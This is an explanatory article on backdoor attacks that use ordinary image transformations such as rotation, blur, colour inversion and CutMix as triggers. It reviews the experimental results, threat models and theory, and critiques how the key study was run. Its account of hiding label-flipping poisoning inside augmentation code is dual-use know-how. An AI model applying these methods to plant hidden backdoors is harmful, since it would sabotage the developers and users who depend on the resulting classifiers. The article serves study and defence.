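# Ordinary image transformations as backdoor triggers

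## Backdoors, triggers and data augmentation

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose, called the target class. The trigger in the best-known early attack was a small mark added to the image, such as a sticker. Researchers later found that rotating the picture, blurring it or inverting its colours can serve as the trigger instead. Developers routinely apply the same operations to their own training images for legitimate reasons, so finding a rotated picture in the training data isn't enough to show that someone planted a backdoor.

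### How a classifier learns, and how it learns a backdoor

A classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in the pixels of an image and puts out one probability for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Training needs a set of images that already have labels. For each image the training program computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gave the listed label a high probability and large when it did not. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole set many times. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that make the sum

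Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ the model and ℓ the loss. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is true.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated a backdoor attack on a plain network trained to read MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or, in a second version, a small pattern of bright pixels. They first checked that this corner is always dark in the genuine images, so that none of them would set off the backdoor. They then stamped the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies false labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. In one version of the attack, a stamped 0 was labelled 1, a stamped 1 was labelled 2, and so on. The resulting network misread 0.48% of clean digits,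 against 0.50% for a network trained only on the genuine images, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the stamped digits.

A backdoored digit classifier could be built from one network that reads digits, a second that detects the trigger, and a switch between them. The attacker usually cannot add these parts, however, because the user has fixed the network's design. Gu and colleagues found that a network with the original design learned to do both jobs when trained on the poisoned data, and they could identify filters in its first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

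Their second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, which they added digitally to the training images. The three backdoored models misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. On clean signs, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the model without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An owner who tested any of these models in the usual way, on held-out images without stickers, would have seen little or nothing wrong.

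### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Work on backdoors therefore reports two numbers where ordinary work on classifiers reports one. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. With T for the operation that applies the trigger and t for the target class, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, define them in effect as

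clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

over images x, with correct labels y, from the test set.

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal, 100 of each, and the target class is "cat". A model trained without the backdoor classifies 940 correctly. The backdoored model classifies 935 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93.5%, half a percentage point lower, which few people would notice. The tester then rotates all 1,000 photographs by 45 degrees, and the backdoored model classifies 980 of them as "cat", so the attack success rate is 98%.

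That figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because 100 of the rotated photographs do show cats. A model with no backdoor could score up to 10% by labelling those correctly. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, report about 10% for unpoisoned models on two ten-class datasets, and 2.33% on a dataset with a hundred classes. A tester can exclude the cat photographs. If the model recognised all 100 of them, the attack succeeded on 880 of the other 900, or 97.8%.

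A third number, the poisoning rate ρ, measures the attacker's effort as the share of training images that carry the trigger. An attacker who adds 50 rotated images to 4,950 clean ones has a poisoning rate of 1%. Attackers have a reason to keep this rate low. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, methods that filter poisoned images out of a training set work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it.

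### What augmentation does to an image

Data augmentation means randomly altering training images in ways that should not change their correct label, such as tilting a photograph of a dog. This gives the developer more varied examples without collecting new ones, and makes the model less dependent on incidental details such as framing and lighting. Random crops and flips are typical, as *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) notes, but developers often use many more operations. In *AutoAugment* (2018), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues used a search program to choose among sixteen operations, including rotation and colour inversion. PyTorch, a widely used software framework for training neural networks, has built-in functions for rotation, Gaussian blur and inversion. Whether an operation is harmless depends on the task. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so the original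 label would be wrong.

Rotating an image by an angle β moves the pixel value at (a, b), measured from the centre, to (a cos β − b sin β, a sin β + b cos β). Most of the new positions fall between the squares of the pixel grid, so the software usually blends neighbouring values to fill the grid, which softens the picture very slightly. The corners are a bigger problem, because a tilted rectangle no longer covers its old frame and standard functions fill the gaps with black. A model could then learn to detect the four black triangles instead of the rotation. In *Just Rotate it*, a study of rotation as a trigger, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) avoided this by rotating a larger area of the original photograph and cropping the result to size.

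Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, without moving anything in the image. The weights follow a bell curve, with a pixel at distance d from the centre getting a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The parameter σ sets how far the averaging reaches, and pixels more than about 3σ away contribute almost nothing. Large shapes remain visible, while fine texture and sharp edges fade.

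Colour inversion changes each pixel independently, replacing the value v in each colour channel with 255 − v on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Black turns white, red turns cyan, and the result looks like a photographic negative. Outlines stay in place. Mid-grey hardly changes, since 127 becomes 128. Inversion has no strength setting, whereas a developer (or an attacker) can choose the angle of a rotation or the width of a blur.

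### One operation, two labels

*Faster AutoAugment* (2019) gives the general form of a legitimate routine, which applies an operation to an image with probability p and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A malicious routine can have the same form. When either routine applies an operation T to an image x with correct label y, the developer's routine passes (T(x), y) to the training program, while the attacker's passes (T(x), t), where t is the attacker's target label.

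The effect on the model is nearly opposite. Take rotation by 45 degrees. With correct labels, the model sees tilted dogs labelled "dog" and tilted horses labelled "horse". An answer that changes with the tilt costs it loss, so training pushes the weights towards ignoring the tilt. Specialists call this invariance. With the target label, tilted dogs, horses and frogs all arrive under the label "cat". They have no animal in common, and upright dogs, horses and frogs still arrive under their own names. The tilt is the one thing that reliably predicts the false label, and training pushes the weights towards using it. For a fixed dataset with n clean and m rotated images, the model minimises

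Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(f_θ(T(xⱼ)), t),

where the first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the poisoned ones. The two sums ask for different answers on different-looking inputs, and a flexible network can satisfy both.

The attacker benefits if the clean data contain few transformed images. Wu and colleagues point out that most real stop signs stand upright, so an ordinary model has had few chances to learn from one at 45 degrees. If the clean data contained many correctly labelled signs at that angle, they would counteract the false labels.

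This is a label-changing attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their original labels, so the attacker has to create the association another way. NIST describes clean-label attacks as more realistic, since an attacker often cannot control the labels, but adds that they typically need more poisoned images.

### Who plants the backdoor

The attacker in *BadNets* is a company or individual that does all the training for the user and can alter the data, the settings or even the weights directly. Transform-based triggers require much less control, and researchers have mainly considered two weaker attackers.

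Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small fraction of poisoned images to the training set, along with their labels, but who has no control over training and knows nothing about the model's design. Developers who collect images from the open internet are exposed to this kind of attack. The poisoned images remain in the dataset, so anyone who opens the right file can see a tilted stop sign with the wrong label.

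The other supplies an augmentation routine. Developers often take such code from open-source libraries without reading it, and Rance and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a routine that sometimes changes the label along with the image. The dataset on disk stays clean because the false labels are created only during training. The routine makes a new random choice each time it handles an image, so no fixed subset of images is poisoned, and the poisoning rate is a probability p per image. To find the false labels, a defender would have to read the code or inspect its output. *Flareon* (2022) describes another attack on augmentation code, a small change that uses motion-based triggers and leaves the correct labels alone.

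In NIST's terms, the data supplier has "training data control" and the author of the routine has "source code control". In both cases, someone must later show the model a triggered image, and the choice of transform limits how they can do so. Anyone can rotate a road sign, but Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2023) concede in the workshop version of *Augmentation Backdoors* that an attacker cannot physically invert its colours. An attacker can, however, invert the colours of a picture before uploading it to a filter that screens images.

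### Easy to detect, but for whom?

The literature uses "detect" in two unrelated senses, sometimes within a few pages. Rance and colleagues call rotation, blur and inversion "simple to detect" and therefore perfect as triggers, but their abstract calls the backdoors "difficult to detect". On a quick reading, these statements can seem contradictory, and the first can seem like strange advice, since attackers don't want triggers that are easy to find.

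The first remark is most likely about the network and the second about people. The paper doesn't say this explicitly, but a later passage supports it by describing the vertical flip, the simple transform with the lowest success rates in the paper's tests, as "more difficult to detect". Those low rates make sense if the network struggled to tell flipped images from ordinary ones, whereas a defender's difficulty in noticing the trigger would give it no reason to work less well.

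A transform is recognisable if the model can easily tell transformed images from untransformed ones. An attack is detectable if a defender, human or software, can find the poisoned data, the altered code or the backdoored model. Whether a transform is recognisable does not determine whether the attack is detectable. For example, a network may easily pick up a strong blur that a developer scrolling through the training images would ignore. Defenders also have tools that look for statistical oddities in the data or try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. NIST warns that reconstruction and inspection methods generally assume a fixed pattern, and a rotation of the whole image is not a fixed pattern. How well these tools work against transform triggers has to be tested by experiment.

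### Three ways to look natural

Much of the appeal of these triggers is that they are "natural", but that word, like "detect", is ambiguous. It can mean that a triggered image passes for a routine augmentation, an unaltered picture, or something people often see.

A colour-inverted photograph of a horse is unremarkable in a batch of augmented training images, but nobody would take it for an unedited photograph, and real horses don't look like that. A photograph of a stop sign that someone has physically tilted by 45 degrees is genuine, though the sight is rare. Slight blur is common in augmented data, passes for an unedited photograph and is familiar to viewers, because out-of-focus pictures are everywhere.

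Patch triggers can also be natural in the sense that the image passes for unaltered. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* fades its corner pattern until it is hard to see in the training images, and the attacker can later show the pattern at full strength to activate the backdoor. Fading the pattern does not make it look like augmentation.

A trigger that is common in ordinary images creates a problem for the attacker that other kinds of natural trigger need not. If blurred photographs are common, some will reach the model by accident and set off the backdoor, and the owner may notice that the model labels every out-of-focus animal a cat. Clean training data will also contain blurred images with correct labels. Wu and colleagues therefore look for triggers that are very rare in training images, much as Gu and colleagues chose a corner of the image that was always dark.

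## The simple transform attack and its first test

The simplest way for augmentation code to plant a backdoor is to transform some of the training images and swap their labels in the same step. Rance and colleagues call this the simple transform attack. Their paper also describes two attacks that keep the labels, one using an image-generating network and one using an augmentation method called AugMix. They tested the simple attack on three standard small-image datasets, with rotation, blur, colour inversion and two other operations. It usually worked almost perfectly, though the results leave some doubt about what the models had learned to detect.

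### The rule the model should learn

The attacker picks a transform T and a label rule F. The rule takes an image's correct label and returns the label the attacker wants instead. If M is the trained model, the goal is

M(T(x)) = F(y)

for every image x with correct label y. For untransformed images the model should still give M(x) = y.

The digit attack by Gu and colleagues fits the same formula. Their T stamped a mark in the corner, and in one version F(y) was y + 1. Rance and colleagues use F(y) = 0, which assigns every transformed image to class 0. This class is the digit 0 for handwritten digits and "airplane" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

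The constant rule is easier for a model to learn than the y + 1 rule, because the model has to recognise only the trigger rather than both the trigger and the digit. High success rates in this test therefore don't guarantee that a transform would work as well with a more elaborate rule.

### What the routine does to a batch

Training programs process images in groups called batches. For each image in a batch, the malicious routine draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is p or less, the routine applies T to the image and replaces its label with 0. Otherwise it leaves the image and label unchanged. The batch stays the same size, whereas Gu and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding stamped copies.

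For example, if p = 0.1 and a batch has 100 digits, ten of each kind, the routine transforms about 10 of them. On average, one of those 10 is already a 0, so its label stays correct, and about 9 images end up with a wrong label.

The routine makes new random draws in every epoch, which is one full pass through the training set, and Rance and colleagues trained for 300 epochs. With p = 0.1 and rotation as the transform, a particular handwritten 7 would appear tilted with the label 0 about 30 times and upright with the label 7 about 270 times. The chance that it would never appear tilted is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion.

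Practically every image therefore appears under both labels, except the zeros, which have only one. Only the tilt can help the model predict the label, because stroke thickness and handwriting quirks are the same in both cases. Random draws also prevent a large network from memorising the triggered images along with their false labels, which it could in principle do with a fixed poisoned dataset, where the same images carry the trigger in every epoch.

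The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the listed label. A model that ignored the tilt could do no better on this 7 than to give probability 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "0", for an average loss of

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

A model that uses the tilt can bring the loss close to zero.

The routine needs access to the labels, so a function that receives only pixels could not carry out this attack. Rance and colleagues do not consider this a major obstacle, because developers commonly implement augmentation as a wrapper around the dataset object, the software that supplies each image with its label. In their 2022 preprint, they also remarked that most of the transforms would not need the label change. In the 2023 workshop version, they dropped that remark and stated that the attack requires the label change.

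The disguise has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Zeros are the only rotated images that the routine labels correctly, so it can't teach the model to recognize rotated digits as genuine augmentation would. A developer who tried the model on a few rotated digits would get 0 for nearly all of them, so the attack depends on the developer testing only with unrotated images.

### Data, models and the missing p

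Rance and colleagues used three image datasets. MNIST, the digit dataset from the *BadNets* experiment, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs, 32 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, so CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

For the digits, they trained a small network with about 50,000 weights and two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-50, a much larger standard network, and for CIFAR-100 a Wide ResNet, a variant with more filters in each layer. They also applied ordinary augmentation to the CIFAR training images, randomly flipping them left to right and shifting them. For each dataset, they trained one model without a backdoor as a baseline.

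They do not state what value of p they used for these runs. The only value they give for the simple attack is in a separate test of defences, where they trained a CIFAR-10 model with the rotation trigger and p set to 10%. The attack success rate was 100% before they applied any defence. The main experiments may well have used 10% too, but that is a guess.

### The results

All figures below are percentages. The number in brackets is the change in clean accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

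| Trigger | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, MNIST | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 9.84 | 10.08 | 2.33 | 99.25 | 94.43 | 78.13 |
| Rotation by 45° | 99.97 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.15 (−0.10) | 94.66 (+0.23) | 77.45 (−0.68) |
| Gaussian blur | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.22 (−0.03) | 94.37 (−0.06) | 77.45 (−0.68) |
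| Colour inversion | 100.00 | 98.96 | 95.91 | 99.27 (+0.02) | 94.05 (−0.38) | 77.54 (−0.59) |
| Vertical flip | 98.51 | 98.73 | 91.94 | 98.76 (−0.49) | 92.46 (−1.97) | 74.97 (−3.16) |
| CutMix with a class 0 image | 80.78 | 99.34 | 99.33 | 98.83 (−0.42) | 94.43 (0.00) | 77.44 (−0.69) |
| CutMix with another class | 84.16 | 99.48 | 99.23 | 98.69 (−0.56) | 94.56 (+0.13) | 77.49 (−0.64) |

On CIFAR-100, the rotation and blur models both assigned every transformed test image to class 0. Each lost 0.68 points of clean accuracy, or 68 extra mistakes on 10,000 ordinary photographs. (The 2022 preprint omits the minus sign for blur, which makes this loss look like a gain.) The vertical flip did worse on both measures. Its model made 316 extra mistakes on the same photographs and failed to assign 806 of the 10,000 flipped images to class 0.

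The smallest differences in accuracy deserve little weight, and the apparent gain from rotation on CIFAR-10 is probably noise. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of images alone. Rance and colleagues also give only one figure for each combination, with no measure of how much it varies between runs.

The losses on CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret. For every attack except the flip, the loss is between 0.59 and 0.69 points. The backdoor could be causing these small losses, but so could a single unusually high baseline run, because Rance and colleagues compare all the attacks with the same baseline figure. The flip's loss of 3.16 points is too large to explain that way.

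### Why the vertical flip does worse

Rance and colleagues don't explain why a model should find the flip hard to recognise. For digits, symmetry is a plausible reason.

A vertical flip mirrors an image top to bottom. The digits 0, 1, 3 and 8 still look like themselves afterwards, so when the routine flips an 8 and labels it 0, the model trains on a nearly ordinary 8 with a different label. If p is 0.1, images like this are labelled 8 nine times out of ten, so the model learns to answer 8 and the backdoor fails on flipped 8s. Flipped zeros cause no conflict because their label is 0 anyway. A flipped digit can also resemble a different digit. A loosely written 2 looks rather like a 5 when flipped, so the false labels on flipped 2s could slightly reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary 5s.

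*Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021), which describes a different kind of digit classifier, lists 0, 1 and 8 as the digits that stay roughly the same under reflection in either direction. In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (2018), Golan and El-Yaniv give more direct evidence of what a network can learn. They trained a network to distinguish 8s from their left-right mirror images, then used its outputs to separate 8s from 3s. The method scored 0.646, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When they trained on 3s and their mirror images instead, it scored 0.957. They expected this because a 3, unlike an 8, looks different in a mirror. To check that 8s were not just a difficult digit, they trained a third network to distinguish 8s from 8s shifted by seven pixels, and the score for 8s rose from 0.646 to 0.919.

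These scores measure how well the method separated the two digits, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the network recognised the mirroring. The direction of the flip also matters. Golan and El-Yaniv mirrored their digits left to right, which changes a 3 a great deal, but Rance and colleagues flipped theirs top to bottom, which hardly changes it.

Symmetry can't have weakened the attack much on MNIST, though. The digits 1, 3 and 8 make up roughly three tenths of the images. If the model had failed to recognise the flip in all of them, the attack would have succeeded on only about 70% of the test images, but it succeeded on 98.51%. Handwriting is probably too lopsided for the problem to be that severe. Many people slant their 1s to the right, for instance, so a flipped 1 leans to the left.

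Photographs are a different case, since few objects look the same upside down. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, trained networks to recognise whether a photograph was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They note that people usually photograph things upright, so the rotation is rarely ambiguous unless the picture shows only round objects. CIFAR-100 has groups of classes for flowers, food containers, and fruit and vegetables, and some of those pictures may well be ambiguous in this way.

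Gidaris and colleagues chose rotations by multiples of 90 degrees partly because software can produce them just by moving pixels around, without leaving artefacts that a network could easily pick up. They argue that a network can recognise such a rotation only if it has first learned to recognise the objects and which way up they normally appear. The same reasoning should apply to a vertical flip, which also only moves pixels. It would help to explain why the flip did worst on CIFAR-100, where even the baseline model misclassified more than a fifth of the ordinary photographs.

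Blur and a 45-degree rotation both blend neighbouring pixels, which leaves a trace throughout the picture whatever it shows. Both reached 100% on the two photograph collections. Colour inversion does not blend pixels, and its results on those collections were lower, at 98.96% and 95.91%. It reached 100% on MNIST, where inverting a digit turns the black background white, so one corner pixel is enough to reveal it. These results fit the idea that a transform works better as a trigger when it is easier to detect, but they cover only four transforms, and the experiment was not designed to test that idea.

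### Tilt or black corners?

Rotation may have left a much cruder trace, in the black corners that standard software adds to a tilted picture. At 45 degrees, the picture covers a regular octagon that makes up 2(√2 − 1), or about 83%, of the frame. The other 17% is black, which in a CIFAR photograph is about 176 of the 1,024 pixels, or 44 in each corner. That is far more than the single bright pixel that the first digit backdoor by Gu and colleagues needed.

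Wu and colleagues deliberately kept such corners out of their images. Rance and colleagues do not mention the problem or describe how they filled the corners, and the rotated examples they print are all digits. If they used the standard setting, their CIFAR models could have reached 100% by responding to the four black triangles. In that case, the attack would be a patch attack with an unusually large patch.

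The random shifts in the CIFAR training data would not necessarily have prevented this. Shifting a picture can leave a black strip along one or two edges, so the data may have included correctly labelled images with some black at the border, but it would not have included ordinary images with four black triangles.

The MNIST results are better evidence that a network can learn the tilt itself as a trigger. The digits are light strokes on a black background, so black corners blend in, and rotation still succeeded on 99.97% of the test images. But the digits are also centred and mostly upright, which makes a 45-degree tilt easy to spot. Photographs are less uniform, but the work of Gidaris and colleagues makes it likely that a network could recognise the tilt in them too, because it used 90-degree turns, which leave no empty corners in a square picture.

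The distinction matters most for an attacker who wants to use a real object. A photograph of a tilted road sign has no black corners, so a model that had learned to respond to the black triangles would probably classify the sign correctly. Rance and colleagues could have helped settle the question with two simple checks on the CIFAR models. They could have painted black triangles on upright photographs to see whether that alone set off the backdoor, and tested rotated photographs with the corners filled in.

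### CutMix as a trigger

The remaining transform in the table combines two images. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, introduced it as an ordinary augmentation method. It cuts a rectangle out of one training image, fills the hole with the same region of another image, and divides the label according to area. If a piece of a cat photograph covers 40% of a dog photograph, the label becomes 60% dog and 40% cat. In symbols, the new label is

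λ y_A + (1 − λ) y_B,

where λ is the share of the first image that remains. Developers have a good reason to use the method. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand categories, it reduced the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.68% to 21.40%.

In the backdoor version, the combined image gets the label 0 in full. Rance and colleagues tested one version that pasted in a piece of a class 0 image and another that used a piece from a different class. With a class 0 piece, a model might succeed just by recognising the pasted object, such as part of an aeroplane on CIFAR-10, where class 0 is "airplane". Using a piece from another class removes that possibility. The two versions came within 0.14 points of each other on both photograph collections, so the models were probably responding to the cut-and-paste itself, perhaps to the sharp edges of the rectangle.

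On MNIST the success rate dropped to 80.78% with a class 0 image and 84.16% with another class, the lowest figures in the table. Rance and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the black backgrounds probably caused it. CutMix takes the patch from the same position in the second image, so if the rectangle falls near the edge of a digit image, it replaces black pixels with black pixels. The "triggered" image is then identical to the original but has a different label.

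Small patches would make this worse. Yun and colleagues draw λ, which sets the patch size, uniformly between 0 and 1, so one patch in ten covers less than a tenth of the image, or at most about 9 by 9 pixels on MNIST. The backdoor paper doesn't state whether its routine used the same sizes.

CutMix also makes the false labels harder to spot. Legitimate CutMix routinely changes labels, whereas legitimate rotation never does, so a rotated 7 labelled 0 is clearly wrong. Rance and colleagues point out that checking labels by hand would therefore work less well against CutMix. A careful reader could still find the false labels, because a legitimate CutMix label gives weight only to the two classes in the picture, and a blend of a dog and a cat labelled "airplane" breaks that rule.

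### What the first test left out

The largest images in the experiment were 32 pixels square. ImageNet photographs are far larger, so success on CIFAR does not show how a trigger would perform on them. This matters especially for blur, because a blur with a radius of a few pixels can remove most of the detail from a tiny image but barely affect a large one.

Rance and colleagues also tested each transform at only one strength. They used a single angle for rotation and do not give the width of the blur, so their results can't show whether a 30-degree tilt or an ordinary out-of-focus photograph would set off the backdoor. Work on other triggers suggests that strength can matter a great deal. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* varied the opacity of a trigger on CIFAR-10 and found that even the best backdoor trained at a single opacity could fall to 10.61% success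 at the least favourable test opacity, which is about what a model with no backdoor scores on ten classes.

The experiment should also have varied the poisoning rate, p. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of backdoor triggers, lists it among the most relevant parameters of an attack, along with the trigger's size, position and colour. Without a range of values for p, or even the one value used, readers can't tell from the table how few false labels the attack needs.

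Rance and colleagues also did not train a model with a patch trigger using the same routine. They describe their results as similar to those of *BadNets*, but that comparison relies on an earlier experiment with different networks, so it would not reveal small differences between a patch and a rotation.

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment directly, though several tested related triggers. *BATT* (2022) used rotation and shifts of the image, but its attacker poisons a fixed dataset and does not touch the training code. *Color Backdoor* (2023) applied the same colour shift to every pixel, which is the trigger most similar to inversion. *Flareon* also attacks augmentation code, but it does not repeat the experiment. These papers add to the evidence that whole-image operations can serve as triggers, but they cannot confirm the figures in the table. Rance and colleagues have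 published their code, so repeating the experiment with several values of p and with the corners filled in should not be difficult.

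## Theory of why a model learns such a trigger

Rance and colleagues' networks learned most of their triggers almost perfectly and lost little accuracy on images without a trigger. Theorists have mostly studied why backdoors work in much simpler models, usually with two classes and a trigger that adds the same fixed pattern to every image. A rotation doesn't add a fixed pattern, so these results apply to it only partly.

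### Room for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when a backdoor is possible. They assume that there are two classes, that the training program looks for a classifier with no errors on the training set, and that at least one available classifier labels every ordinary image correctly. The attacker transforms images from one class, gives them the other class's label and adds them to the training set. The transformation must leave the true label unchanged, as tilting a photograph of a dog does.

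Whether this works depends on how much the available classifiers can differ on inputs that never occur in ordinary data while still labeling ordinary data correctly. Digits with a bright corner pixel could be one group of such inputs. Suppose two classifiers label all ordinary data correctly but give this group opposite labels. The training data could then lead the model to learn either label for the group without reducing its accuracy on ordinary data. Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity as the largest number of separate groups of this kind that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination while still labeling ordinary data correctly.

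A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and classifies the image by the sign of the total. Suppose its images have 784 pixels, as in MNIST, and 100 of those pixels are dark in every ordinary image. The weights on those 100 pixels always multiply zero, so training can set them to anything without changing the answer on an ordinary image. By Manoj and Blum's result, the capacity is at least 100. If the classifier's boundary passes through the origin and ordinary data fill a solid region on both sides of it, the capacity is zero, because any change in the boundary mislabels some ordinary inputs.

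They prove that an attack exists if and only if the capacity for triggered images is at least one. The number of poisoned images the attacker needs depends on the complexity of the classifiers and the desired success rate, but not on the number of clean images. The poisoning rate can therefore be tiny in a large enough training set.

Wu and colleagues use this result to explain that rotation works as a trigger because the model can combine one function for upright images with another for tilted ones. The theorem allows any transform that preserves the label, so rotation qualifies in principle. But if some ordinary photographs are already tilted by 45 degrees, the model can't give those their correct labels and also give the target label to every image the attacker tilts. The capacity is then zero, and the theorem rules the attack out because it requires a classifier that makes no errors on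 ordinary data. A real attacker would accept a few errors on tilted photographs, so in practice it matters how rare those photographs are.

### Why the rule is cheap to learn

Spare capacity shows that a second rule can fit, but not that training will find it easily. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, started with a model already trained on clean data and calculated how far its weights must move to acquire a backdoor. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves upwards in each direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned images, and η the ratio of poisoned to clean images. To a first approximation, further training shifts the weights by

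δ = −η H⁻¹g.

This shift lowers the average loss on poisoned images by η gᵀH⁻¹g and raises the average loss on clean images by ½η² gᵀH⁻¹g. With one poisoned image for every hundred clean ones, the reduction is 200 times as large as the increase. The clean loss rises so little because the original weights minimize it, and small shifts away from a minimum barely change the loss. The approximation holds only for small shifts.

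Zhang and colleagues find that the shift stays small when the trigger is strong enough to make g large and uses a feature that varies little in clean data. They derive the low-variance condition for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, where the clean loss is flattest along such features. Examples of these features are a blank corner of an image and a rare word in text.

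Later work proved the low-variance condition for other simple models. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that the best trigger lies in the direction in which clean data vary least. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily weak trigger can succeed there. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved that low-variance directions also favor the attack in a linear model with a squared loss. They found the same pattern when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes.

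Wu and colleagues apply both conditions to rotation, noting that road signs vary little in angle and that a large tilt changes the image a great deal. They measure the strength of a tilt by a clean model's loss on tilted images.

This is a reasonable analogy, but the proofs don't cover it. Tilting a photo of a dog changes different pixels from tilting a photo of a horse, so no fixed pattern of pixels corresponds to a 45-degree tilt. The argument holds only if some layer inside the network turns the tilt into a feature that is roughly the same for every image.

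*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) found such features for other triggers. The researchers took 33 backdoored vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, and fed them pairs of images with and without the trigger. Averaging the difference in the models' internal values gave one direction per model. When the researchers edited the weights to remove that direction, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. One of the triggers was WaNet, which slightly warps the image, so the pixel changes depend on the picture, as they do with rotation. The researchers did not test rotation.

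A weaker trigger also works on a model that can build its own features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a model that has one adjustable nonlinear feature. For the linear classifier, the required trigger strength is proportional to ρ^(−1/2), where ρ is the poisoning rate, so cutting the rate to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. With the adjustable feature, the required strength is proportional to ρ^(−1/4), so the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

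Their proof assumes that the feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When they trained the feature normally, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, neural networks that could adjust their features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than networks with frozen features. All these triggers were fixed patterns.

### A model of rotation angles

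Wu and colleagues also offer a small probability model made specifically for rotation. Suppose the angles of ordinary photographs follow a bell curve around 0° with standard deviation σ. The attacker turns some of them by an angle β, so the poisoned angles follow a bell curve with the same spread around β. An ideal classifier sees an image at angle x and works out which group it probably came from. If D and D_b are the densities of the clean and poisoned angles, the probability that it gives to the target label is

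P(x) = ρD_b(x) / [(1 − ρ)D(x) + ρD_b(x)].

The paper misprints the last term as ρD(x). With that denominator, the probability for a 45-degree trigger in the example below would be about 250, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Dividing P by 1 − P leaves ρD_b(x) / [(1 − ρ)D(x)]. The two bell curves have the same constant in front, which cancels. Wu and colleagues cut each curve off 180 degrees from its centre, but ignoring this makes no practical difference here. Taking logarithms gives

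ln[P/(1 − P)] = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + [x² − (x − β)²]/2σ²
= ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + (βx − β²/2)/σ².

The term with ρ is negative, because poisoned images are rare. The other term is the evidence from the angle, and at x = β it equals β²/2σ². With a poisoning rate of 1%, the rarity term is −4.60. If σ is 10 degrees, which is an illustrative guess and not a measurement, the results are:

| Trigger angle β | Evidence from the angle | Log-odds of the target label | Probability of the target label |
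|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.13 | −3.47 | 3% |
| 30° | 4.50 | −0.10 | 48% |
| 45° | 10.13 | 5.53 | 99.6% |

The odds are even when

β = σ√(2 ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)),

which is about 30 degrees here. Doubling σ doubles this angle, which is the low-variance condition in another form. The poisoning rate matters much less. Cutting it from 1% to 0.01% raises the break-even angle only to 43 degrees.

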